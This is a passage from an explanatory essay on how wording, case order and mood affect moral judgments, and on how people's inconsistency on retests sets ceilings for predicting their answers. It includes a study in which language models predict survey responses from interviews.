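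McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. They measured each effect by *d*, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The average for between-subjects experiments was 0.50. By a common conversion, this is equivalent to 61% of one group and 39% of the other approving of an option that would otherwise divide people evenly. Tversky and Kahneman's original result comes to about 1.2 on the same scale, so the most famous example is far from typical. (The average for within-subjects experiments was 0.67, but this version of *d* uses a different standard deviation and is not comparable.)

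Even the average of 0.50 is probably too high. There were suspiciously few small experiments with weak effects, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals preferred positive results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got one. When they added 93 hypothetical results to replace the missing ones, the average fell to 0.22, equivalent to a split of about 55% to 45%. The correction is rough, but it suggests that when the options are otherwise evenly matched, wording typically shifts the share of people who approve by about ten points.

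They also checked whether the effect depended on the kind of scenario, the participants or the setting, using the uncorrected results:

| Comparison | *d* | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original / modified disease problem | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Human lives at risk / not at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
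| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

The effects varied widely between experiments, and these comparisons explain little of that variation. McDonald and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the effect in a new experiment could reasonably be anywhere from zero to twice the average.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of experiments suggests. The disease problem and its close variants supplied 207 of the 243 effect sizes in the comparison of scenarios. It is debatable whether this problem measures moral judgment at all, because it asks people which programme they favour. Demaree-Cotton (2014) left it out of her review, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, for this reason. Classic dilemmas may be less sensitive to wording. In *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, 1,040 people answered a trolley dilemma,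 and framing made no significant difference to their choices. As in the invented example, this doesn't show that individuals would have answered every version the same way.

Changing the word for moral disapproval has little effect on people's answers. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people in the United States about 15 acts, including lying, incest and drunk driving. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that each act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", depending on their group. Half saw "morally" before the adjective. Average agreement ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Adding "morally" lowered agreement by 0.19 points overall, but by 0.72 for eating disgusting food, presumably because many people find this repulsive without thinking it immoral.

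O'Hara and colleagues found that wording affected judgments of taboo and disgusting acts, but the average ratings stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint. They infer that the choice of adjective changed how strongly people condemned an act but not whether they condemned it. Because these are group averages, some individuals may still have crossed the midpoint.

The way people give their answer can matter more than the adjective used in the question. According to *Moral preference reversals* (2024), moral judgments can fully reverse from one kind of task to another, even when the same people do both. People who trusted their intuitions more were more susceptible to these reversals. Survey answers may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would say in a different format, even if the facts of the case stay the same.

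### Order

The typical order effect involves two trolley dilemmas. In *Switch*, someone can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In *Footbridge*, the dilemma from the retest study, someone can push a man into the trolley's path. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, but fewer approve of turning it if they have just judged the push.

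Lanteri and colleagues (2008) gave both dilemmas to about 60 people. Of those who saw Switch first, 94% found it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78% of those who saw Footbridge first. The share who thought it was *obligatory* was 34% in the first group and 11% in the second. Answers about pushing the man barely changed, at 46% and 48%. Other researchers have also repeatedly found that order shifts answers to one case in a pair but not the other.

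O'Hara and colleagues' study shows this in more detail, because it had far more participants and included a third trolley case, Loop, in which the side track bends back towards the five. Loop always came between the other two cases. The ratings below, averaged over the eight wordings, show how strongly people agreed that the act was wrong.

| Dilemma | Switch first | Footbridge first | Difference |
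|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.07 | 4.09 | 1.02 |
| Loop | 2.95 | 4.85 | 1.90 |
| Footbridge | 5.12 | 5.54 | 0.42 |

Judging the push first made people judge both other cases more harshly, Loop most of all. Loop's position in the series never changed, so the difference must come from what people had judged just before it. Order changed ratings by an average of 1.17 points across the three dilemmas, about three times the largest average difference between adjectives.

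The size of the order effect varies greatly between experiments. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) presented five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable one. The share who said the trolley should not be turned in Switch was 32% in one order and 68% in the other, but each group had only 25 people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked 1,389 non-academics whether causing a death by acting was morally equivalent to causing one by failing to act. Order shifted the share who said yes by 16 percentage points in one scenario and 11 in the other. Because its sample was larger, this study is probably a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

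Order effects also occur with more ordinary questions. Haidt and Baron (1996) told people about a man who sells his car by lying about whether it was made in a year with a known defect. In different versions, the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Lying to the friend was rated as worse than lying to the stranger by 88% of people when the stranger came first, and by 66% when the friend came first.

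In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases in five studies. In one pair, a patient who wanted to die asked a court whether he could end his life in a hospital so that his organs could save two others. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Order affected decisions in both civil and criminal cases. As with the trolley dilemmas, it changed answers to one case in a pair but not the other.

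In the trolley experiments, people usually treat Switch more like Footbridge after judging Footbridge. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares this effect to a ratchet, because earlier cases seem to make people stricter but not more lenient. In some pairs of cases in the legal studies, however, the second judgment unexpectedly moved away from the first. Neither of the leading explanations fits all these results well.

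One explanation is that people want to appear consistent. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save five may feel awkward about approving a similar trade a minute later. But the same desire should make people who have approved of Switch more willing to push the man, and it should never make two judgments less alike. The other explanation is that some cases draw attention to a consideration that people would otherwise overlook. Footbridge may make them notice that saving more lives means killing someone, while Switch doesn't draw their attention to anything comparable in Footbridge. This would explain the asymmetry, but the legal researchers could not reproduce the effect when they tried to draw attention to the relevant considerations in other ways.

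*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* describes a further possibility, that the emotional reaction to pushing a man carries over to the next case. If Footbridge alerts people to something relevant, their later verdict on Switch is better informed and perhaps closer to their considered judgment. If it only upsets them, a verdict on Switch given before Footbridge is the better guide.

Individual answers to Footbridge may change with the order even though the average holds steady. Lanteri and colleagues' results are compatible with anywhere from 2% to 94% of people giving a verdict on the push that depends on the order. The true share is probably near the bottom of this range, since it would be odd for large and opposite effects to cancel almost exactly, but the averages cannot confirm this.

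### Mood

To study mood, researchers induce feelings in participants that are unrelated to the case being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, such as "often". Participants then read about Dan, a student council representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those whose disgust word appeared in the story judged Dan morally suspect. One explained that he "seems like he's up to something".

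Other experimenters used a foul-smelling spray, a dirty room, a film clip or a bitter drink. Related studies tested whether people became more lenient when made to feel clean, for instance by washing their hands or unscrambling sentences containing words about cleanliness. Many of the samples were tiny. The bitter drink experiment had 54 participants in three groups.

The effects of disgust and cleanliness on moral judgment have mostly not held up. In a meta-analysis of 50 studies, Landy and Goodwin (2015) found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of only *d* = 0.11, and the effect fell to about zero once they corrected for publication bias. Schnall and colleagues' two cleanliness studies had 40 and 44 participants, and when Johnson and colleagues (2014) repeated them with 229 and 126, they found no effect. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists further problems,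 including experiments in which the predicted effect appeared even though people reported no more disgust than the comparison group.

There is less evidence on positive moods. In Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), people who watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge than people who watched a dull documentary. The comedy did not change their approval of turning the trolley in Switch. Strohminger and colleagues (2011) compared two pleasant emotions. Amusement made people more accepting of such acts, but the uplifting feeling of witnessing somebody's goodness made them less accepting, so good moods may have no general effect. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed only 53 articles on 36 influences, including mood, so most of the individual findings rest on little evidence.

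The evidence for mood effects is therefore far weaker than the evidence for wording and order effects. The wording effect, measured in tens of thousands of participants, remains after a severe correction for publication bias, and many separate teams have found order effects. The disgust effect disappears under the same kind of correction, and the evidence on positive mood comes largely from small studies with conflicting results about which emotions have which effects. But the mood experiments used mild and brief moods, so they cannot rule out that rage or grief changes people's moral judgments.

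In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) points out that many findings about subtle cues in people's surroundings have failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up. Researchers used to treat both kinds of effect as signs that trivial influences easily change people's judgments, but Knobe suggests that people have stable intuitions that contradict each other. He feels drawn to the certain option when the disease problem mentions lives saved and to the gamble when it mentions deaths, even though he knows the two versions are equivalent, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has seen through it. If he is right, a person's answer to each wording could be quite predictable even though the answers conflict.

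### How many judgments survive reframing?

Philosophers disagree about whether framing effects are large enough to undermine trust in moral judgments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of several of these studies, argues from these effects against *moral intuitionism*, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He reasons that incompatible verdicts on the same act cannot both be correct, so judgments that depend on framing need independent support before we trust them.

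Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing can cause mistakes but asks how often it does. In her view, the argument works only if there is a high enough chance that the framing *determined* the verdict, meaning that the person would have judged differently in the other version. She estimates this chance from the difference between groups. In the study about the dishonest car seller, the gap between 88% and 66% implies that order determined 22% of judgments and that the other 78% would have stayed the same. Across 30 statistically significant effects, nearly all from changes of order, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

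That average excludes experiments that found no effect, which would raise it, and the disease problem, which would lower it. Several of the larger effects may also not be framing effects. In one study, 53% of people thought a traveller called Jim was obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19% thought so when the traveller was "you". Demaree-Cotton argues that what people know about their own character and likely reactions, but not about Jim's, could be morally relevant.

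McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation itself. They argue that a difference between groups is not the chance that framing determines a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that it hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. Under the limits given earlier, the share of people in the car study whose answer depends on the order could be anywhere from 22% to 46%, so between 54% and 78% of judgments would be the same in either order. Demaree-Cotton's method always produces the highest share of unchanged judgments that the data allow, because it assumes that nobody moves in the opposite direction to the group.

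Her assumption is more reasonable for some purposes than for others. A person who moves against the trend may be wavering, in which case the framing did not determine their answer. So the 80% might be roughly right as an estimate of how many judgments do not depend on framing. But it is almost certainly too high as an estimate of how many people would give the same answer if asked again in the other version, because ordinary inconsistency would also change some answers.

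The philosopher Joshua May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly, so it does not undermine moral beliefs in general. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes his estimates and adds that framing would be a problem even if they were correct. Rehren defends a similar position. Suppose framing determines one judgment in five. He compares this to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are inaccurate. If you pick one at random, you should not trust its reading without checking it. He argues that even an error rate of 10% would be too high, because moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and wars, and scientists would not accept measurements that were wrong that often.

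The thermometer analogy makes the problem look worse than the estimate implies. If there is a correct answer, a person whose verdict depends on which of two versions she sees is right in one and wrong in the other. When both versions are equally common, a framing effect that determines 20% of judgments makes only 10% of them wrong. People whose verdict never changes can also be wrong, but not because of the framing. That 10% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as a clear example of too much, though whether it is acceptable depends on what the judgment is for.

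Order, wording and mood may affect everyday moral judgments less or more than they affect judgments in experiments. Most of these studies use difficult and unfamiliar dilemmas, and Demaree-Cotton cites research on other topics in which framing had less effect on strongly held attitudes. But real situations can contain several influences at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such influences combine, and McDonald and colleagues still listed this as an open question seven years later.

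It is also unclear whether framing affects everyone some of the time or some people nearly all of the time. An average of 20% fits both. Demaree-Cotton suspects that some people are more susceptible to particular kinds of framing but nobody is entirely immune. This matters for prediction because if the same people always change their answers, a few repeated questions could identify them, and a predictor could be much more confident about everyone else.

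## How inconsistency turns into a limit on accuracy

Suppose Ana would pick patient A eight times out of ten if she kept seeing the same two kidney patients. Someone who knew this would do best to predict "A" every time, and would still be wrong two times out of ten. Her inconsistency therefore limits how accurately anyone can predict her next answer. But researchers seldom know a person's odds. They usually have only two answers to each case, and must work out the limit from how often the two match.

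### Retest agreement is a floor under the ceiling

In the simplest model, each answer is a random draw with fixed probabilities, like the roll of a loaded die. The probabilities may differ between people and cases, but they are the same every time the same person judges the same case, and earlier answers do not affect later ones. The possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the largest of these is written max *p*.

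A predictor that names a particular answer is right as often as the person gives that answer, so the best policy is to name the most frequent one. Mixing does not help. A predictor that copied Ana's habits by naming A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always named A would be right 80% of the time. Writing E for the average over people and cases, the ceiling is

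*C* = E[max *p*].

Retest agreement is a different quantity. Two independent draws both produce the first answer with probability *p*₁², both produce the second with probability *p*₂², and so on, so

*A* = E[*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …].

Ana's retest agreement is 68%, but a predictor can be right about her more often than that. Always naming her most frequent answer succeeds 80% of the time. Copying an earlier answer succeeds only 68% of the time, because one time in five that answer is the unusual one. Retest agreement is therefore a lower bound on the best accuracy a predictor can achieve.

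No probability is larger than max *p*, so *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … is at most max *p* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …). This product equals max *p* because the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over people and cases proves that *A* ≤ *C*.

There is also an upper limit. The square of max *p* is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so it cannot exceed the sum. And the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so *C*² ≤ E[(max *p*)²] ≤ *A*. For any number of possible answers, then,

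*A* ≤ *C* ≤ √*A*.

With only two possible answers, the upper limit is tighter. If the more frequent answer has probability *m*, retest agreement on that case is *a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². This rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*m* − 1)², so *m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2, and agreement on a single case fixes its ceiling exactly. A study that reports only an average over many cases gives less information. Because the square-root curve flattens as it rises, the average of *m* is at most the value of the curve at the average agreement:

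*C* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

The ceiling reaches this limit when every case is equally uncertain. It falls to *A* when the person is certain about some cases and equally likely to give either answer on all the others. The table shows three invented people whose retest agreement is the same to the nearest percentage point.

| How often the person gives her most frequent answer | Retest agreement | Ceiling |
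|---|---|---|
| 100% on two-thirds of cases, 50% on the rest | 83% | 83% |
| 98% on seven cases in ten, 60% on the rest | 83% | 87% |
| 90.5% on every case | 83% | 91% |

Asking these people about the same cases more times would reveal differences that an overall agreement figure does not show. The first person would keep changing their answers on the same third of the cases, while the third person's changes would be scattered over all of them.

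### Cover and Hart's inequality

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found the same two-answer limit in 1967 for the *nearest-neighbour rule*, a classification method that gives a new item the label of the most similar item on record. With enough items, the most similar one is nearly identical to the new one, so its label is effectively a second draw from the same probabilities. The copied label is therefore wrong as often as two answers to the same question differ, which is 1 − *A*.

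Cover and Hart compared this with *R*\*, the lowest error that any rule could achieve, which is 1 − *C* here. They showed that the nearest-neighbour error approaches a value no greater than 2*R*\*(1 − *R*\*). Their proof required some smoothness in the data, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed that requirement. Substituting 1 − *C* for *R*\* gives 1 − *A* ≤ 2*C*(1 − *C*), and solving for *C* gives the limit derived above.

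Since 1 − *R*\* is at most 1, the nearest-neighbour error is never more than twice the lowest possible error. For retests, this means that even the best possible predictor has an error rate at least half the rate at which a person's two answers disagree. If people contradict themselves on 30% of cases, every predictor will be wrong on at least 15% of all cases. The same limit holds when there are more than two possible answers.

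### Two published figures

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that a quarter of verdicts on six dilemmas changed within about a week, so retest agreement was 75%. Their count treats "neither" as a third verdict. With *k* possible answers and a given max *p*, the sum of squares is smallest when the other answers are all equally likely, which leads to a slightly tighter limit than √*A*:

*C* ≤ (1 + √((*k* − 1)(*kA* − 1)))/*k*.

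With three possible verdicts and 75% agreement, this gives 86%, so the ceiling on predicting a verdict is between 75% and 86%. The ceiling is between 88% and 94% for the surgeon dilemma, where 12% of verdicts changed, and between 65% and 79% for the gas leak, where 35% changed.

The lower figure of 14%, which counts only verdicts that crossed the midpoint, is harder to convert into a ceiling because if "neither" is compatible with both sides, a predictor can answer "neither" every time and never be wrong. A fairer figure for two verdicts excludes everyone who moved onto or off the midpoint. About 16% of the remaining verdicts crossed it (slightly more if some people answered "neither" both times), which puts the ceiling between about 84% and 91%.

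The kidney studies estimate 1 − *C* directly, because Keswani and colleagues measured how often people departed from their own most frequent answer. Their departure rates of 6–20% imply accuracy ceilings of 94% for the easiest pairs of patients and 80% for the hardest. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the same quantity in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to study people who label data for machine learning. They call the answer a labeller would give most often the *primary label*, and estimate the chance of departing from it using questions that labellers answered more than once.

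However, these ceilings are somewhat too high, because people who answer only a few times look more consistent than they are. The table shows the departure rate that a researcher would find on average after six answers, which is how many a person gave over three of Keswani and colleagues' sessions.

| True departure rate | Average measured rate after six answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 33% |
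| 50% | 34% |

The bias is negligible for people with a clear preference but large for those who are nearly indifferent, so the size of the correction depends on who produced the departures. Most of Keswani and colleagues' participants completed four or five sessions, which reduces the bias. If everyone departed equally often on the hardest pair, the measured 20% would be less than one percentage point too low. If all the departures came from people answering at random, the true rate would be roughly 28% and the ceiling on accuracy roughly 72%.

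Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, analysed this problem for classification with two labels, where the lowest possible error is the average probability of the less likely label. They prove that estimates of this error from a limited number of labels per item are generally biased, and that the bias shrinks as the number of labels per item grows. The bias disappears if a separate source shows which label is more likely.

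Without such a source for Ana, a researcher can find her most frequent answer in half of the sessions and count how often she departs from it in the other half. This estimate errs in the opposite direction, because the answer chosen will sometimes not be her real favourite. Her true departure rate should lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

### Ceilings for ratings

For ratings, a similar argument starts by splitting each rating into a stable part *T*, which is the same on every occasion, and noise *e*, which averages zero and is unrelated to *T* and to the noise on other occasions. Anything that two ratings of the same case have in common must then come from *T*, so the retest correlation is the stable share of the variance:

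*r* = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*e*)).

A predictor with no information about *e* can do no better than match *T* exactly. The correlation between *T* and an actual rating is var(*T*) / √[var(*T*) × (var(*T*) + var(*e*))], which simplifies to √*r*. The predictor's correlation with the next rating therefore cannot exceed √*r*, and the share of variance it explains, which is the square of that correlation, cannot exceed *r*. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) uses the same result from classical test theory to judge how well image models predict people's ratings of whether pictures look authentic.

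The average retest correlation of 0.66 in the dilemma study limits a model's correlation with people's ratings to 0.81 and its explained variance to 66%. For the gas leak, the retest correlation was 0.55, which limits the model's correlation to 0.74. A model whose predictions correlated at 0.70 with people's ratings on the six dilemmas would exceed the average retest correlation but still be well below the 0.81 ceiling.

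These ceilings apply to predicting who will rate a dilemma higher than other people do, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong computed their correlations across people. The ceiling for predicting which dilemmas one person will rate higher than other dilemmas depends on that person's correlation across dilemmas. In the invented example with six dilemmas, Ana's correlation was 1 even though half of her verdicts flipped, so a high ceiling on correlation does not guarantee a high ceiling on accuracy in predicting verdicts.

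The predictor may also be noisy. If training the same model twice produces different predictions, a single copy cannot match *T* perfectly. Re Depaolini and Hasson allow for this by setting the ceiling at the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With 0.66 for the people and 0.90 for the model, the ceiling falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

Designers of *recommender systems*, which suggest films or products based on users' ratings, call their version of this limit the *magic barrier*. They often score a system by its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings. Even a system that exactly predicted every user's average rating for every film would have an error equal to the standard deviation of *e*. Researchers can estimate this barrier by having users rate the same films twice, because the variance of the difference between the two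 ratings is twice the variance of *e*. If the squared differences average 2, the variance of *e* is 1, and no system can have a typical error below one point.

A system that scores better than the barrier has probably learned random noise in the test data instead of people's tastes. Ishida and colleagues recommend the same check for classifiers, because a model that beats the lowest possible error may have overfitted the test set.

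Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels. The average of *n* ratings has the same stable part, but the variance of its noise is only var(*e*)/*n*, so its reliability is

*r*ₙ = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is predicting the majority among several answers to the same case. The table starts from a retest correlation of 0.66 for ratings. For verdicts, it starts from people who give their most frequent answer 80% or 60% of the time.

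| Answers combined | Ceiling on correlation | Ceiling on verdicts (80%) | Ceiling on verdicts (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 94% | 68% |
| 9 | 0.97 | 98% | 73% |

Combining a person's repeated answers to a question raises the ceiling on accuracy quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are close to indifferent. If they are equally likely to give either answer, the ceiling stays at 50% however many answers the researcher combines.

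Researchers often average ratings from different people instead of repeated ratings from one person. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people to rate how strongly various properties apply to words. For words without context, a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.40, which would limit a predictor's correlation with it to 0.63. Averaging eight people's ratings raised the reliability to 0.84 and the limit to 0.92.

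But this kind of averaging also removes lasting differences between people, which may be what a predictor of moral judgment is supposed to capture. A high ceiling on accuracy for a group's average rating does not make any one member of the group easier to predict.

### The ceiling depends on what the predictor knows

Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time in one wording and 30% of the time in another, and the two wordings are equally common. Overall, the person says "yes" 60% of the time, so a predictor that isn't given the wording can be right at most 60% of the time. A predictor that is given the wording can predict "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. It is then right 90% of the time on the first and 70% on the second, so its maximum accuracy is 80%. The person is equally inconsistent in both cases, but without the wording, a predictor gets at least 40% of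 answers wrong instead of 20%.

The wording of the repeated question determines which of these ceilings a retest estimates. If researchers repeat each question in the same wording, the person's two answers match 70% of the time, and the two-answer formulas put the ceiling between 70% and 82%, which includes the 80% ceiling for a predictor that knows the wording. If they pick a wording at random each time, the answers match 52% of the time, and the range is 52% to 60%. If they always switch to the other wording, the answers match 34% of the time. The formula for the upper limit then requires the square root of a negative number, because the two answers no longer come from the same probabilities.

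Knowing who is answering can matter even more. On the most evenly divided pair in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 53% of all choices went to one patient, so a predictor given only the pair could have been right at most 53% of the time. People gave their own most frequent answer to this pair 86% of the time, so a predictor given that answer for each person could have reached 86%. A predictor given whatever tips Ana's decision on a particular day would have a ceiling of 100%.

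Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, illustrate the same point with stocks and planets. Predicting whether a stock will rise with 55% accuracy from its past returns is a striking success, while 55% would be a terrible score for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. They propose measuring a model's *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the model delivers:

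completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

In the wording example, a model that always predicts "yes" has an error of 40%, and a coin toss has an error of 50%. If the available information excludes wording, the lowest possible error is also 40%, so the model is 100% complete. If it includes wording, the lowest possible error is 20%, and the same model is 33% complete.

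When completeness is low, a better model could therefore extract more from the information already available, but when it is high, further progress requires new information. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, was 95% complete despite large errors, while the best model they tried for predicting how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. They warn that completeness depends on which cases the experimenters choose.

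The lowest possible error can be estimated by using one part of the data to build a table of the best prediction for each distinct case, then testing the table on the rest. This method needs many answers to every case, so it would work for the six repeated kidney pairs but not for the randomly generated pairs, most of which a participant sees only once.

### When the assumptions fail

Memory can make retest agreement too high. If people repeat a share *s* of their second answers from memory, measured agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)*A* instead of *A*. If Ana repeated half of her answers this way, her measured agreement would be 84%, which is above the 80% ceiling on predicting a fresh answer from her. If only one in ten second answers in the dilemma study came from memory, the range for the ceiling would fall from 75–86% to about 72–84%.

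Real changes of mind have the opposite effect, and they invalidate only one of the two limits. Suppose a person's possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on at first, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on later. The chance that the two answers match is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …, which still cannot exceed the largest *q*. Retest agreement therefore remains a lower bound on the best possible accuracy of a predictor that knows the person's current odds. But the upper limit no longer holds. If everyone held firm views and reversed them all between two sessions, retest agreement would be zero, yet someone who knew about the reversal could predict every later answer.

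The available evidence suggests that lasting changes in judgment raise the upper limit only moderately over short periods. In Rehren's data, about a fifth of the variance in rating changes appeared to be permanent. If a fifth of the changed verdicts were also permanent, which is a crude assumption, agreement would be about 80% without them, and the upper limit would rise from 86% to 89%. In the kidney study, models fitted to one person's separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). The correction could be much larger over years or after a serious illness.

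Answers can also depend on each other because a temporary state lasts from one question to the next. Suppose that Ana favours an act 90% of the time when she is cheerful and 30% of the time when she is gloomy, and is in each mood equally often. By the same arithmetic as for the two wordings, answers a few minutes apart would match 70% of the time, and answers weeks apart only 52%. A retest within a single sitting therefore estimates the ceiling for a predictor that can observe her mood, and overstates it for one that can't.

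A lasting mood can also shift many answers together, as when all six of Ana's ratings rose by two points. This leaves the average ceiling unchanged but makes scores from a single session unreliable. A predictor tested on one of her bad days might look much worse than it is.

### The limit on the judge

Inconsistency also limits how often a person can be right. Suppose that each case has one correct verdict that stays the same on both occasions she judges it, whether that is a moral truth, her considered judgment or a hospital's policy. When she gives two different answers to the same case, at least one must be wrong. If her answers disagree in a share *D* of cases, her average error rate across both occasions is therefore at least *D*/2. The argument needs no other assumptions, including any about probabilities, memory or independence.

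A quarter of verdicts on the six dilemmas changed, so people's average error on them was at least 12.5%. On the gas leak, it was at least 17.5%. These minimums hold whichever verdicts are correct, including "neither".

The limit is stricter if a person's answers are random draws with fixed probabilities. No fixed verdict can match her answers more often than her most frequent answer does, so her error rate is at least 1 − *C*. For Ana and the two kidney patients, *D* is 32%, so the simple argument gives a minimum error of 16%, while this model gives 20%.

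*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a related limit for groups of people who label the same data. It assumes that when one labeller is right about an item, another is no less likely than usual to be right about it. The chance that two labellers agree is then at least the product of their accuracies, so with many labellers, their average accuracy is at most about the square root of their average agreement. By the same reasoning, a person who is equally accurate on two occasions and gives the same answers 75% of the time can be at most 86.6% accurate, slightly below the 87.5% from the simple argument.

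A predictor can be more accurate than the person it predicts if it is scored against the correct verdict rather than her next answer. If Ana gives the correct verdict 80% of the time on each case, she is wrong 20% of the time, but a predictor that always gives her most frequent answer is always right. If she gives the *incorrect* verdict 80% of the time, the same predictor is always wrong, while she is still right 20% of the time.

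Consistency does not show which of these situations holds. Xu and colleagues point out that two labellers who give identical answers can both be wrong. With two possible verdicts, a disagreement rate of 25% is compatible with any average error from 12.5% to 87.5%, because the matching answers could all be correct or all be mistaken. Ben's verdicts on the six invented dilemmas never changed, so his minimum error is zero, but he could still be wrong about all six.

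## How close present predictors come to the limit

Researchers need a lot of information about each person, and a second set of answers from the same people, to see how close a predictor comes to its ceiling. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected both from 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer questioned each of them for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then took a personality test, played several economic games and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

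In the November 2026 version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and had it predict how each person would answer 150 of the survey questions. It never received any answer it was predicting.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographics only | 60.4% |
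| Claude, given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given both | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, given both | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's demographics, such as age, race and party, improved predictions by about one percentage point. The interviews helped much more, partly because people had revealed their answers to about one question in ten and had said enough to work out the answers to about four in ten. The most accurate predictor was a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on other participants' answers to the same 150 questions, but such answers would not be available for a new question.

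### Normalized accuracy

Researchers often divide a predictor's accuracy by the retest agreement of the people it predicts, and call the result *normalized accuracy*. It is 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5) for Claude with both sources of information and 95% for the fine-tuned model. By this measure, both appear to have hardly any room for improvement.

But retest agreement is only the ceiling's lowest possible value. The square-root formula puts the ceiling between 79.5% and about 89% when agreement is 79.5%, so a perfect predictor could have a normalized accuracy of up to 112%. If the ceiling is 89%, Claude reached 82% of it and the fine-tuned model 84%. The same calculation for each type of question gives the following ranges.

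| Type of question | Questions | Fine-tuned model | Retest agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered scale | 80 | 65.8% | 72.3% | 72–85% |
| Two options | 52 | 86.1% | 88.4% | 88–94% |
| Unordered categories | 18 | 85.7% | 86.0% | 86–93% |

On the unordered questions, the model's normalized accuracy is almost exactly 100%, yet a better predictor might still gain seven points.

Even predictors that ignore the question have a normalized accuracy well above zero. Always giving the sample's most common answer scores 75%, and random guessing scores 44%. The completeness measure of Fudenberg and colleagues avoids this by counting only the improvement over a naive guess. If the naive guess is the most common answer, the fine-tuned model achieved 53% to 79% of the possible improvement and Claude achieved 45% to 67%, depending on where the ceiling is.

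Real changes of opinion would make retest agreement too low an estimate of the limit. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) treats people's retest reliability as a lower bound for this reason. Over two weeks the effect is probably small. Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent on 108 of 131 shared questions than people who answered the General Social Survey repeatedly at two-year intervals, as one would expect if opinions mostly change slowly. People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make retest agreement too high. The interview may matter too, because participants gave it just before they first answered the survey. If it captured something of their mood at the time, Claude had information about variation that counts as noise in the retest.

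### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

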